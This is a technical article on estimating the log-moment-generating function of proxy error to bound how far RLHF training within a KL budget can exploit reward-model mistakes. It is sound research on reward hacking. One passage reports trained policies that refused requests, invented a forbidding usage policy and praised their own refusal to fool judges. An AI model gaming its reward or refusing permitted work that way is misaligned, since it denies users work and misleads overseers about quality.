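# Estimating the Moment-Generating Function of Proxy Error from Finite Samples

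## The quantity to be estimated and what it is for

The moment-generating function of proxy error measures how far an automatic score overrates a machine-learning model's outputs, weighting the worst overratings most heavily. It matters when developers train a model to earn a high score that only imperfectly reflects what they want. The main case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to turn a language model into a usable assistant. Developers collect human judgements of the model's outputs, fit a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This training tends to find outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. Developers usually guard against this by keeping the trained model close to the original, and a standard inequality converts that closeness into a limit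 on how much error the training can exploit. The limit depends on the moment-generating function, which developers have to estimate from data.

Suppose a language model summarizes news articles. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a model uses to choose its outputs, and the model before optimization is the reference policy, π0. The reward model gives each summary a score, called the proxy reward. An editor checks the summary line by line against the article and scores it on the same scale, and the editor's score is the true value. The proxy error e is the proxy reward minus the true value. A fluent summary with an invented quotation might get 8 from the reward model and 3 from the editor, so e = 5. A dull but accurate one might get 5 and 6, so e = −1. Positive errors are the dangerous ones, because training pushes the model towards outputs with a high proxy reward even if their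 true value is low.

Developers usually measure a new policy's closeness to the reference policy π0 with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π, this is the average of ln(π(y)/π0(y)) over outputs y drawn from π. Each output is an article together with its summary, and both policies are given the same articles, so the average is over articles as well as summaries. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. If π produces only summaries from a subset that π0 produces 5% of the time, and keeps their relative probabilities, the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. Another policy draws n summaries from π0 and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved under mild conditions that this policy's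 divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16. The KL budget, D, is the largest divergence that developers allow.

### The inequality

For any λ above 0, the moment-generating function M(λ) is the average of exp(λe) over outputs of the reference policy, where e is the proxy error. Its natural logarithm is the log-MGF, ψ(λ). The exponential makes large positive errors count far out of proportion to their frequency. At λ = 2, an error of 5 points weighs about 22,000 times as much as an error of zero.

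The derivation uses a third distribution alongside π and π0. Reweight the reference policy in proportion to exp(λe), so that an output y gets probability π0(y)·exp(λe(y))/M(λ). This is the tilted distribution, πλ. Writing out the KL divergence of π from it gives

KL(π‖πλ) = KL(π‖π0) − λ·(mean error under π) + ψ(λ).

A KL divergence is never negative. The right-hand side is therefore at least zero, and rearranging it gives

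mean error under π ≤ (KL(π‖π0) + ψ(λ))/λ, for every λ above 0.

This is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, also called a change-of-measure inequality because it bounds an average under one distribution using an average under another. Mroueh derives it in language-model notation. *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) uses the same identity to examine how much a bank's portfolio could lose if its statistical model were wrong.

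Since the inequality holds for every λ, one may pick the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. The result is the exploitation bound:

B(D) = the minimum over λ > 0 of (D + ψ(λ))/λ.

(If no λ attains the minimum, the limiting value replaces it.) Every policy within budget D has a mean error of at most B(D), so its mean true value is at least its mean proxy reward minus B(D). If the trained summarizer averages 9 points from the reward model and B(D) is 2, its summaries are worth at least 7 points on average. An editor could instead mark a sample of the finished model's summaries, but that would test only one policy after training, whereas B(D) covers every policy within the budget before training.

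The bound also cannot be lowered without assuming something more about the policy. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, proved that B(D) equals the largest mean error within the KL budget. They also proved that a tilted distribution attains this mean whenever the best λ lies inside the range where M is finite, except in one special case, described below, where the error has a maximum. A real training run optimizes the proxy reward rather than the error, so its mean error may well be below B(D).

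### How the budget picks λ

Suppose the errors follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Then ψ(λ) = λ²σ²/2, and the expression to minimize is D/λ + λσ²/2. Its derivative, −D/λ² + σ²/2, vanishes at λ = √(2D)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(D/2), and

B(D) = σ√(2D).

If the errors have a mean other than zero, that mean is simply added. The table works this out for σ = 1 point.

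| KL budget D (nats) | Best λ | B(D) (points) | Reference outputs with an error above B(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 12.5 | 5 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |

The last column shows why M(λ) is hard to estimate. Tilting a Gaussian shifts its centre to B(D) without changing its shape, so half of M(λ) comes from errors above B(D). At a budget of 8 nats, only one reference output in 32,000 has an error that large.

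Something similar happens outside the Gaussian case. Setting the derivative of (D + ψ(λ))/λ to zero gives the equation that Breuer and Csiszár use to find the worst case:

λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ) = D.

The left-hand side is the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the reference policy, and ψ′(λ) is the mean error under the tilted distribution. Because ψ is convex, the left-hand side grows with λ. A larger budget therefore requires estimating ψ at a larger λ, where rarer and larger errors dominate the average. An estimate of ψ that is very accurate at λ = 1 may be useless at λ = 4.

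The Gaussian formula can badly underestimate B(D). Suppose that 999 summaries in 1,000 have no error and one has an error of 10 points. The mean error is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the Gaussian formula with D = 2 gives 0.64 points. Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, derived the exact answer for variables with only two values. The worst policy changes only the share of bad outputs, from p under the reference policy to q, and its divergence is q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). With p = 0.001 and a divergence of 2 nats, q is 0.386, so the policy can produce the bad summary 39% of the time instead of 0.1%. B(2) is therefore 3.86 points, six times what the Gaussian formula gives. At 6.9 nats, which is ln(1/0.001), the policy can produce only the bad summary, and B(D) stops growing because it has reached the largest possible error.

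Mroueh shows that σ√(2D) is still an upper bound on the rise in the mean for every sub-Gaussian variable, meaning one whose log-MGF after subtracting the mean never exceeds λ²σ²/2. Here σ is any constant that satisfies this condition, and it can be much larger than the standard deviation. In the example of the rare 10-point error, the standard deviation is 0.32, but the smallest σ that works is 2.7. Using the sample standard deviation as σ therefore assumes the shape of the distribution without testing it.

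### The same quantity in finance

Researchers in financial risk have studied B(D) for more than a decade as the entropic value-at-risk, with losses in place of errors. *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid, 2012) introduced it as the tightest bound that the Chernoff inequality gives on two older measures, value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with some small probability, called the tail level. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss in that worst fraction of cases.

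By the Chernoff inequality, the share of reference outputs with an error of at least a is at most M(λ)·exp(−λa). Setting this bound equal to exp(−D), where D is the KL budget, and solving for a gives (D + ψ(λ))/λ. So B(D) is the entropic value-at-risk of the proxy error at tail level exp(−D). The conditional value-at-risk at the same level is the mean error of the worst exp(−D) share of reference outputs. A policy that produces only those outputs has a KL divergence of exactly D nats from the reference, so its mean error cannot exceed B(D). In the Gaussian case with σ = 1 and D = 2, the worst share is 13.5% of outputs and their mean error is 1.6 points, while B(D) is 2.

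Because the two quantities are identical, results on computing entropic value-at-risk, and on estimating it from data, also apply to the exploitation bound. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler note that the expression to minimize is convex in 1/λ, so a simple one-dimensional search will find the minimum. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* (2024) gives explicit formulas for the exponential, gamma, Laplace and several other distributions, where previously only the normal had one. The convention for the level α varies across this literature. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler use a confidence level, with 1 − α = exp(−D), so a budget of 3 nats corresponds to α = 0.95. Delbaen uses α for exp(−D) itself, as do Ganguly and Křetínský in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026), so the same budget corresponds to α = 0.05.

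Ganguly and Křetínský also object that the measure ignores any outcome to which the reference distribution gives zero probability. When they raised the loss from such an outcome from 50 to 1,000, the entropic value-at-risk did not change. This is harmless for the summaries, since a policy that produced an output impossible under π0 would have an infinite KL divergence and exceed any budget. The objection is stronger for the articles, because the budget restricts what the model writes, not what users ask it to summarize, and B(D) carries no information about kinds of article that were missing when it was estimated.

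### Light and heavy tails

Everything so far assumes that M(λ) is finite for some λ above 0. Errors with that property are called light-tailed. M(λ) is finite for every λ if the errors are Gaussian, but only for λ below 1 if they are exponential, with a share exp(−x) above x points. The exploitation bound is also a good deal worse for exponential errors. With the mean subtracted and a standard deviation of 1, B(2) is 3.5 points and B(8) is 10.4, compared with 2 and 4 for Gaussian errors. Mroueh covers such cases with a bound of the form σ√(2D) + cD, whose second term grows in proportion to the budget.

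Errors are heavy-tailed when M(λ) is infinite for every λ above 0. The standard example is a power law, such as when the share of errors above x falls like 1/x³. However small λ is, exp(λx) grows faster than this share shrinks, so the average of exp(λx) is infinite. Every candidate (D + ψ(λ))/λ is then infinite too, which makes the bound vacuous.

The worst case for such distributions is infinite, so the inequality is not too crude for them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, then for any target and any KL divergence above zero, some distribution has a mean reward above the target and a divergence below that amount. Breuer and Csiszár had proved the corresponding result for portfolio losses in 2013. The argument applies to any numerical function of the outputs, including proxy error.

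Raising the probability of errors above a high threshold t to c/t, for some fixed c, adds roughly c or more to the mean error, because each of those outputs has an error greater than t. The resulting KL divergence from the reference distribution is about (c/t)·ln(1/s) nats, where s is the share of reference outputs with errors above t. How large this divergence is at high t therefore depends on how fast ln(1/s) grows with t.

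Suppose errors under the reference policy are never below 1 point, and the share above x is exactly 1/x³, so the mean error is 1.5 points. A new policy raises the share of errors above a threshold t to c/t, with c = 10. At t = 1,000, that share rises from one in a billion to 1%, and the mean error rises to 16.5 points, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the mean is again 16.5 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats, and the new policy behaves like the reference policy in all but one output in 100,000. With exponential errors, the same change requires a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold. In that case ln(1/s), where s is the reference policy's share of errors above t, grows as fast as t, which offsets the smaller share of outputs changed.

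Kwa and colleagues then extend the result to language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, adding a given token to a given text always has the same result, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Under those conditions, any reweighting of finished texts corresponds to some policy, so a language model could in principle implement the harmful distribution. If the true value is light-tailed, its mean returns to the reference level as the KL divergence goes to zero. Together, these results imply the "catastrophic Goodhart" of the paper's title, in which policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward but true value no better than the reference model's.

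Kwa and colleagues show that when error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the mean true value under the best policy grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty. The tails must be light enough for a best policy to exist at every penalty, which rules out exponential tails. They find the same divide between light and heavy tails when outputs are selected for exceeding a proxy threshold instead of through a KL penalty, under somewhat stronger assumptions about the tails. Independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail without it. In one of their examples, the error has light tails and averages zero at every true value, but is present only when the true value is middling, and selecting on the proxy gains nothing in the limit. A finite B(D) limits the damage without requiring independence, which is a reason to prefer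 it as a guarantee, although it does not guarantee any improvement.

The heavy-tailed result shows that harmful policies exist within the budget, but not that training will find one. Also, a language model with a maximum length can produce only finitely many texts, so its errors have a largest value and M(λ) is never literally infinite. Kwa and colleagues therefore call errors effectively heavy-tailed if they follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to some very large value. The bound B(D) is then finite but can be far too large to be useful.

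### Errors are visible only where someone has checked

Whether a KL budget protects anything thus depends on the upper tail of the error distribution, which is hard to observe. A reward model can score a million summaries using only computing time, but measuring the errors also requires the true values, which an editor has to judge by checking each summary against its article. Mroueh likewise notes that the true reward, which he calls the golden reward, is expensive to obtain, and that its tails are unknown even where those of the proxy reward are known.

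The proxy scores also cannot substitute for the errors. Kwa and colleagues lacked true values, so they examined the scores of open reward models. They treat light-tailed scores as strong evidence of light-tailed error, but concede that error and true value could both be heavy-tailed while their sum is not. Even if a developer clipped the proxy reward to between 0 and 10 points, one summary in 50,000 could libel somebody and have a true value of −500. Its error would be at least 500 points, yet the reward model's output would look ordinary. An estimate of ψ(λ) therefore has to come from the summaries that the editor has marked, perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand, but errors that occur once in 32,000 summaries can be decisive at a budget of 8 nats.

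## Collecting labelled errors from the reference policy

A labelled error combines an output, its proxy reward and its true value. The developer has to draw the output from the reference policy itself, with the same instructions and sampling settings, because another model's summaries would have a different error distribution. The developer must also decide who determines the true value and on what scale, how far to trust the labels, and how to spread them over prompts. (A prompt is the input that a model responds to, in this case an article.)

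### Where the true value comes from

Human judgement is usually the closest to what developers want, but it is expensive and fallible. An editor in a hurry may overlook a wrong date in an otherwise good summary, so that a large error is recorded as a small one.

A cheaper option is a gold reward model, a stronger model whose scores stand in for the truth. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied proxies of 1 to 2 billion parameters and used the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. The two gold models agreed with each other on 91.4% of response pairs, but judges from other model families agreed with the gold score on only 85% to 87%. Both gold models are from the same series, so their closer agreement may reflect similar training rather than accuracy.

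Even very strong judges make many mistakes on hard material. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-using agents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7% on the hard cases, and a single pass over the full set cost about $100. That is too expensive for a training reward, which needs millions of verdicts, but estimating ψ(λ) needs perhaps a few thousand. Accuracy is therefore a bigger problem here than cost.

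For some tasks a program can check correctness, by comparing an answer with a key or running code against tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such checkers and found mistakes in both directions. When answer checkers err, they mostly reject correct answers, often because of formatting or notation. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. These mistakes make the proxy look worse than it is, so the bound comes out too high but remains safe. Code tests tend to err the other way, accepting wrong programs whose errors then stay hidden. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejects, although only about half of those programs were wrong. Correctness can also be narrower than quality, since a program may pass every test and still be insecure.

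### Putting the proxy and the truth on one scale

In the summary example, the editor and the reward model both score out of 10. Real reward models rarely have such a convenient scale. Developers usually train them on comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers output A to output B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that, because only the difference between the two rewards matters, adding any constant C(x) to all the scores for a prompt x does not change the fit to the data. The constant can differ for every prompt. This does not apply to reward models trained on ratings of single outputs.

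The unit of reward is arbitrary too. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that multiplying the rewards and the randomness of the raters' choices by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot separate the scale of the rewards from the amount of randomness.

Changing the unit of both scores together does no harm. If both are measured in tenths of a point instead of points, every error is ten times as large, the new M(λ) equals the old M(10λ), and B(D) is also ten times as large. If the proxy and the truth have different units, the inequality still holds, but the bound may be useless.

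Suppose the task is a mathematics problem and the true value is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the reference policy's answers are wrong and get a score of 0. A quarter are correct and get 2, and another quarter are correct and neatly laid out, and get 10. The reward model always ranks correct answers above wrong ones, but the errors are 0, 1 and 9, and at a budget of 0.69 nats B(D) is 7.4. A policy that gives only correct answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and a mean score of 6. The bound therefore guarantees only that its mean true value is at least −1.4. The actual value is 1, and no policy's could be below 0. The bound is this loose because the eight-point premium for layout counts as error.

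The problem is harder to notice when a score's range is too small. If all scores lie between 0 and 0.1, the mean score cannot exceed 0.1, so the guarantee can never show that more than a tenth of the answers are correct. Yet B(D) looks excellent, because neither it nor any error can exceed 0.1.

The usual remedy is calibration, which replaces each score with an estimate of the true value at that score. In the mathematics example, a score of 0 becomes 0, scores of 2 and 10 both become 1, and B(D) falls to zero. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calibrates with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function of the score closest to the labels in squared error. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that isotonic regression overfits when the scores take few distinct values, and recommends Platt scaling, a logistic curve with two parameters, when labels are scarce. With either method,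 the developer should fit the curve on some labels and measure the errors on others. Otherwise the errors will look too small, because the curve was fitted to the same labels. After calibration, the guarantee applies to the trained policy's mean calibrated score, not its mean raw score.

Calibration corrects the average error at each score but not the errors on individual answers, so a rare bad answer with a high score still has a large error. If the true label is 0 or 1 and the calibrated score is between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1, so M(λ) is finite for every λ. But this bound is partly an artefact of binary labels, which give a libel and a misspelt name the same value.

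When the truth is a gold model's score, a simpler approach is to normalize both scores. Wang and colleagues subtract each reward model's mean on outputs from the reference policies and divide by its standard deviation. They use "rent" to mean the difference between the normalized proxy and gold scores, which is the proxy error in units of standard deviations. Normalizing gives the two scores the same mean and spread, but it leaves the prompt constants C(x) in place and does not make one unit of proxy correspond to one unit of truth. If the scores have a linear relationship and a correlation of 0.5, outputs with a proxy score two standard deviations above the mean have a gold score only one standard deviation above the mean, on average.

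*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) also avoids the scale altogether, by replacing scores with ranks among 32 responses to the same prompt. Ranks are enough to detect whether picking the top-scoring of N responses starts to lower correctness, but they cannot be used to estimate M(λ), which depends on the size of the errors.

### Noise in the labels

Suppose the editor's score is the true value plus a random slip η, which averages zero and does not depend on the output. The recorded error is e − η, and the average of its exponential is a product:

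recorded M(λ) = M(λ) × (average of exp(−λη)).

The second factor is the moment-generating function of the noise. Because the noise averages zero, Jensen's inequality implies that this factor is at least exp(0) = 1. The recorded M(λ) is therefore too large, which makes the bound conservative. If the true errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the slips are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.75, the recorded errors have a standard deviation of 1.25, and B(2) is 2.5 points instead of 2. Averaging over four editors with independent slips lowers B(2) to 2.14. The slips may be larger for some outputs than for others, as long as they average zero for each output.

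That condition fails at the ends of a scale. If a summary is worth 0 out of 10, an editor can err only by overrating it, so the slips on the worst summaries average more than zero. Those summaries also matter most to M(λ). When the truth is binary, every slip on a wrong answer marks it as correct and so hides an error.

Random oversights of this kind have a limited effect on the bound. Suppose the judge overlooks each bad output with probability at most a, and otherwise records its error correctly. The recorded M(λ) is then at least (1 − a)·M(λ), so the recorded ψ(λ) is too low by at most ln(1/(1 − a)). Adding that amount to the budget D makes the bound valid again. For a judge who overlooks half of all bad outputs, the addition is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In the earlier example, where one summary in 1,000 has an error of 10 points and B(2) is 3.86, this judge would record one bad summary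 in 2,000, and the uncorrected bound would be 3.5 points.

But if the judge always overlooks that flaw, every recorded error is zero and so is the bound. No correction based on an average error rate can fix this, because a judge could be right about 99.9% of all summaries and still miss every one that contains the flaw.

### Blind spots that the judge and the proxy share

The dangerous outputs are those that mislead both the judge and the proxy. Eisenstein and colleagues studied this with reward models built on five pretraining runs that differed only in random seed. They used one reward model to pick the best of several outputs and the others to score its choice. Models from the same pretraining run also scored the chosen outputs too highly, while models from other runs gave them significantly lower scores. A gold model built on the same base as the proxy would therefore hide part of the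 error. Using different runs helped but did not fully solve the problem, because all the reward models shared some flaws, such as scoring formulaic answers too highly.

Choosing a judge from another company may not help much either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges from the GPT, Claude and Grok families on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge, the average error correlation was only 0.07, which is mildly encouraging for a developer with a small proxy and a much stronger judge.

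Adding judges does not remove a mistake that most of them make. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tuned judges from four laboratories to be strict and had them mark factual answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. Rejecting correct answers inflates the measured error, but a vote would also fail to correct judges who mostly accept the same wrong answers, which hides error.

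Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a case of that other direction in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained small judges to imitate a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained policies to maximize the small judges' scores. Some policies learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. The gold judge scored these outputs highly. So did GPT-4.1, which preferred one such policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. If the gold judge's scores were treated as the truth, these outputs would have almost no proxy error. The training used no KL penalty, so the result does not show how often a reference policy would produce such outputs, but the gold labels would miss the errors in any that it did produce.

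It helps to treat the gold model as a second proxy. The proxy error is the sum of two differences:

proxy − truth = (proxy − gold) + (gold − truth).

Under any policy within the budget, the mean of each difference is at most that difference's exploitation bound, so the sum of the two bounds limits the mean proxy error. The developer can estimate the first bound from thousands of gold-model scores. The second still needs human labels, and its estimate has the same problem with rare, large errors. A gold model therefore saves human effort only to the extent that its errors are smaller than the proxy's or have a lighter tail.

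### One pool of outputs, or one estimate per prompt

So far M(λ) has been an average over all prompts and responses together, which makes it a pooled quantity. If the distribution of prompts is fixed, a tighter bound is available. Let Mₓ(λ) be the average of exp(λe) over the reference policy's responses to prompt x alone, and let ψₓ(λ) be its logarithm. Apply the inequality to each prompt separately, then average over prompts. The KL budget already limits an average over prompts, as in Mroueh, so D carries over unchanged:

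mean error under π ≤ (D + average of ψₓ(λ))/λ.

The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of ψₓ(λ) is at most the logarithm of the average of Mₓ(λ), which is the pooled ψ(λ). The per-prompt bound is therefore never worse than the pooled one. The pooled bound also covers policies that change which articles users submit, which no summarizer can do. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler's proof that B(D) is the largest possible mean error includes those policies.

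The per-prompt bound can be much lower than the pooled bound. In the example of the rare 10-point error, if every article has the same 0.1% chance of a bad summary, the two bounds agree and B(2) is 3.86 points. If instead one article in 1,000 always gets a bad summary and the others never do, ψₓ(λ) is 10λ for that article and zero for the others. The average is 0.01λ, so the per-prompt bound is 0.01 + 2/λ, which approaches 0.01 as λ grows, while the pooled bound is still 3.86. The per-prompt bound is lower because the policy already fails on that article every time, so training cannot make it fail more often.

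A developer with one summary per article would see the same data in both cases. Telling the cases apart takes many responses to the same prompt. Suppose the bad summaries are spread evenly and the developer labels eight summaries for each of 1,000 articles. Fewer than 1% of the articles will have a bad summary among their eight, and putting the sample averages into each ψₓ(λ) gives a bound of about 0.08 points, when the correct value is 3.86. The pooled estimate uses all 8,000 labels at once, including about eight for bad summaries, and would usually be much closer to the correct value. With few responses per prompt, the pooled version is therefore safer, even though it is looser.

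As a compromise, the developer can subtract from each error a quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt, compute the pooled bound for what remains, and add the mean of c(x) back. This works because c(x) has the same mean under every policy. A natural choice for c(x) is the mean error of a few other responses to the same prompt.

Suppose the errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.8 between article means and 0.6 within each article. The table gives the bound at a budget of 2 nats.

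| Method | Standard deviation that enters the bound | Bound (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Pooled, after subtracting the mean error of four other summaries of the same article | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Per-prompt, with ψₓ(λ) known exactly | 0.60 | 1.2 |

Five summaries per article recover most of the gain here. Subtracting c(x) also removes the arbitrary constants C(x) of a Bradley–Terry reward model, which would otherwise inflate the pooled bound.

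### Responses to the same prompt are not independent

Eight summaries of one article provide less information than eight summaries of different articles, because they share whatever makes that article hard to summarize and their errors tend to be alike. The sample average of exp(λe) is still unbiased, but it varies more. With k responses per prompt and correlation ρ between them, its variance is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times that of an independent sample of the same size. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect.

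Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested automatic checkers of mathematical answers on eight answers from a small Qwen model to each of 24,998 prompts. The checkers' errors on answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, which gives a design effect of 4.7, so eight answers are worth about 1.7 independent ones. At that correlation, 4,000 labels on 500 articles would be worth about 850 labels on separate articles. Xin cautions that some of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the prompts rather than the form of the answers. The cause doesn't matter for a pooled estimate, because either one correlates the errors.

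The correlation ranged from about zero (answers with a unit attached) to 0.69 (answers with square roots), so a developer should measure it rather than reuse a figure from elsewhere. The relevant ρ is also the correlation of exp(λe), not of e. When λ is large, ρ depends mainly on whether a prompt that has produced one disastrous response is likely to produce another.

The same problem arises when several judges mark one output. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that counted every judge's vote as a separate observation with one that used a single observation per item. In up to 28% of their comparisons, the difference between two systems was significant only under the first test. The equivalent precaution for M(λ) is to average exp(λe) within each prompt and estimate the uncertainty from how much those averages vary between prompts.

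If the pooled bound is good enough and every label takes the same effort, one response per prompt is the best use of the labels. But the effort may differ, because an editor who has already read the article can mark a second summary of it much faster than the first.

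## The sample average and its downward bias

Once a developer has labelled errors from the reference policy, the simplest way to estimate the exploitation bound is to replace true averages with sample averages. Statisticians call the result a plug-in estimate. For n labelled errors e₁, …, eₙ, the procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a grid of values of λ. The Gaussian formula √(2D)/σ, with the sample standard deviation as σ, gives a sensible centre. The grid can run from a hundredth of that value to a hundred times it, in equal ratios.
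2. At each λ, average exp(λeᵢ) over the n errors to get M̂(λ).
3. Take the natural logarithm to get ψ̂(λ).
4. Compute (D + ψ̂(λ))/λ at each λ and keep the smallest value, which is the plug-in bound B̂(D).

The second step can exceed the range of a computer's arithmetic. Ordinary double-precision numbers stop at about exp(709), so a single libellous summary with an error of 500 points breaks the calculation at λ = 2. The log-sum-exp trick avoids this by factoring out the largest error in the sample, m:

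ψ̂(λ) = λm + ln((1/n) × the sum of exp(λ(eᵢ − m))).

Every exponent is now zero or negative, so nothing can overflow, and any term that rounds to zero was too small to matter. After step 4, a finer search around the best grid point locates the minimum more precisely.

Suppose the editor has marked ten summaries, with errors of −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 5 points, and the KL budget is 1 nat.

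| λ | ψ̂(λ) | (1 + ψ̂(λ))/λ | Weight on the 5-point error | Weighted mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 5.13 | 26% | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 3.70 | 52% | 2.92 |
| 0.65 | 1.34 | 3.61 | 67% | 3.63 |
| 1 | 2.81 | 3.81 | 89% | 4.59 |
| 2 | 7.70 | 4.35 | 99.7% | 4.99 |

The smallest value in the third column is 3.61, so the plug-in bound is about 3.6 points. The plain average of the ten errors is 0.7.

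The last two columns come from the derivative of ψ̂:

ψ̂′(λ) = (sum of eᵢ·exp(λeᵢ)) / (sum of exp(λeᵢ)).

This is a weighted mean of the recorded errors, with weights proportional to exp(λeᵢ). It is the sample version of the mean error under the tilted distribution. At the best λ it equals the plug-in bound, which is why the third and fifth columns cross near λ = 0.65. At that λ, one of the ten summaries already has two-thirds of the weight. If the editor had given that summary one point more or less, the bound would have moved by about two-thirds of a point.

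Other fields use the same estimator. Physicists estimate ψ from repeated measurements to work out how likely rare fluctuations are, and *Convergence of large deviation estimators* (Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette, 2018) uses the weighted mean above for this. In machine learning, *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020) trains models by minimizing ψ̂(λ)/λ, computed on the training losses, instead of the average loss. A positive λ focuses training on the examples with the largest losses, and as λ grows the objective approaches the largest loss.

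Li and colleagues also define a two-level version, with one λ within groups of examples and another between groups. When the groups are prompts, setting the two values equal gives the pooled estimate, and letting the between-group λ go to zero gives the average of the per-prompt estimates.

### Why the estimate is too low on average

M̂(λ) has no bias. Over many repeated samples of n outputs, its average is exactly M(λ). Its logarithm does have a bias, because the curve ln x lies below each of its tangent lines. Taking the tangent at M(λ) gives

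ln M̂(λ) ≤ ln M(λ) + (M̂(λ) − M(λ))/M(λ).

The last term averages to zero over repeated samples, so the average of ψ̂(λ) is at most ψ(λ). This is Jensen's inequality again. The two are equal only if M̂(λ) never varies from sample to sample.

Minimizing over λ can lower the estimate further, because the minimum tends to fall where the sample happens to make (D + ψ̂(λ))/λ too small. Since B̂(D) is the minimum over all λ, it is at most (D + ψ̂(λ))/λ for any fixed λ, and the average of that expression is at most (D + ψ(λ))/λ. At the λ that gives the true bound, (D + ψ(λ))/λ equals B(D), so the average of B̂(D) is at most B(D).

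To find the size of the bias at a fixed λ, expand the logarithm one term further:

ψ̂(λ) − ψ(λ) ≈ (M̂(λ) − M(λ))/M(λ) − (M̂(λ) − M(λ))²/(2M(λ)²).

The first term averages zero. The average of (M̂(λ) − M(λ))² is the variance of exp(λe) divided by n, and Rohwer and colleagues give that variance as M(2λ) − M(λ)². To first order, then, the average of ψ̂(λ) falls short of ψ(λ) by

(M(2λ)/M(λ)² − 1)/(2n).

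For Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio M(2λ)/M(λ)² is exp(λ²). At a budget of 2 nats, the best λ is 2. With 1,000 labels, the formula then gives a bias of 0.027 in ψ̂, or 0.013 points in the bound, which is small compared with the true bound of 2 points.

Because the bias is proportional to 1/n, splitting the labels into batches increases it. If a developer divides 10,000 labels into ten equal batches, computes ψ̂(λ) in each and averages the results, the first-order bias is ten times that of a single estimate from all 10,000. The per-prompt estimate splits the labels further, taking a separate logarithm for every prompt, which is why it was far too low in the earlier example with eight summaries per article. Having several responses to the same prompt also increases the bias of the pooled estimate, because the design effect multiplies the variance of M̂(λ).

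Small batches cause the same bias during training. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, train language models on human preferences but replace the average win rate with a convex risk measure, a family that includes ψ(λ)/λ. Most such measures have no unbiased sample estimate, so taking smaller training steps does not remove the error. They use a second, faster process to track the bias during training and correct for it. The problem is milder in their setting than for proxy error, because a win probability always lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much its exponential can vary.

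### An example where the formula breaks down

Sadana (2025), in *What's hidden in the tails*, presents joint work with Erick Delage and Angelos Georghiou on the entropic risk measure, which is ψ(λ)/λ with losses in place of errors. In their first example, an insurer charges the entropic risk of a random loss as the premium. The loss follows a gamma distribution with shape 10 and scale 0.24, so its mean is 2.4. They compute plug-in premiums from samples of 50, 100, 200 and 500 losses, for λ up to 2.

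Here M(λ) is (1 − 0.24λ)⁻¹⁰. At λ = 1 the ratio M(2λ)/M(λ)² is 2.9, so with 50 losses the first-order formula gives a bias of 0.019 in ψ̂(1), against a true ψ(1) of 2.74. At λ = 2 the ratio is (0.52²/0.04)¹⁰, or about 2 × 10⁸, and the formula gives a bias of about 200,000 nats even with 500 losses.

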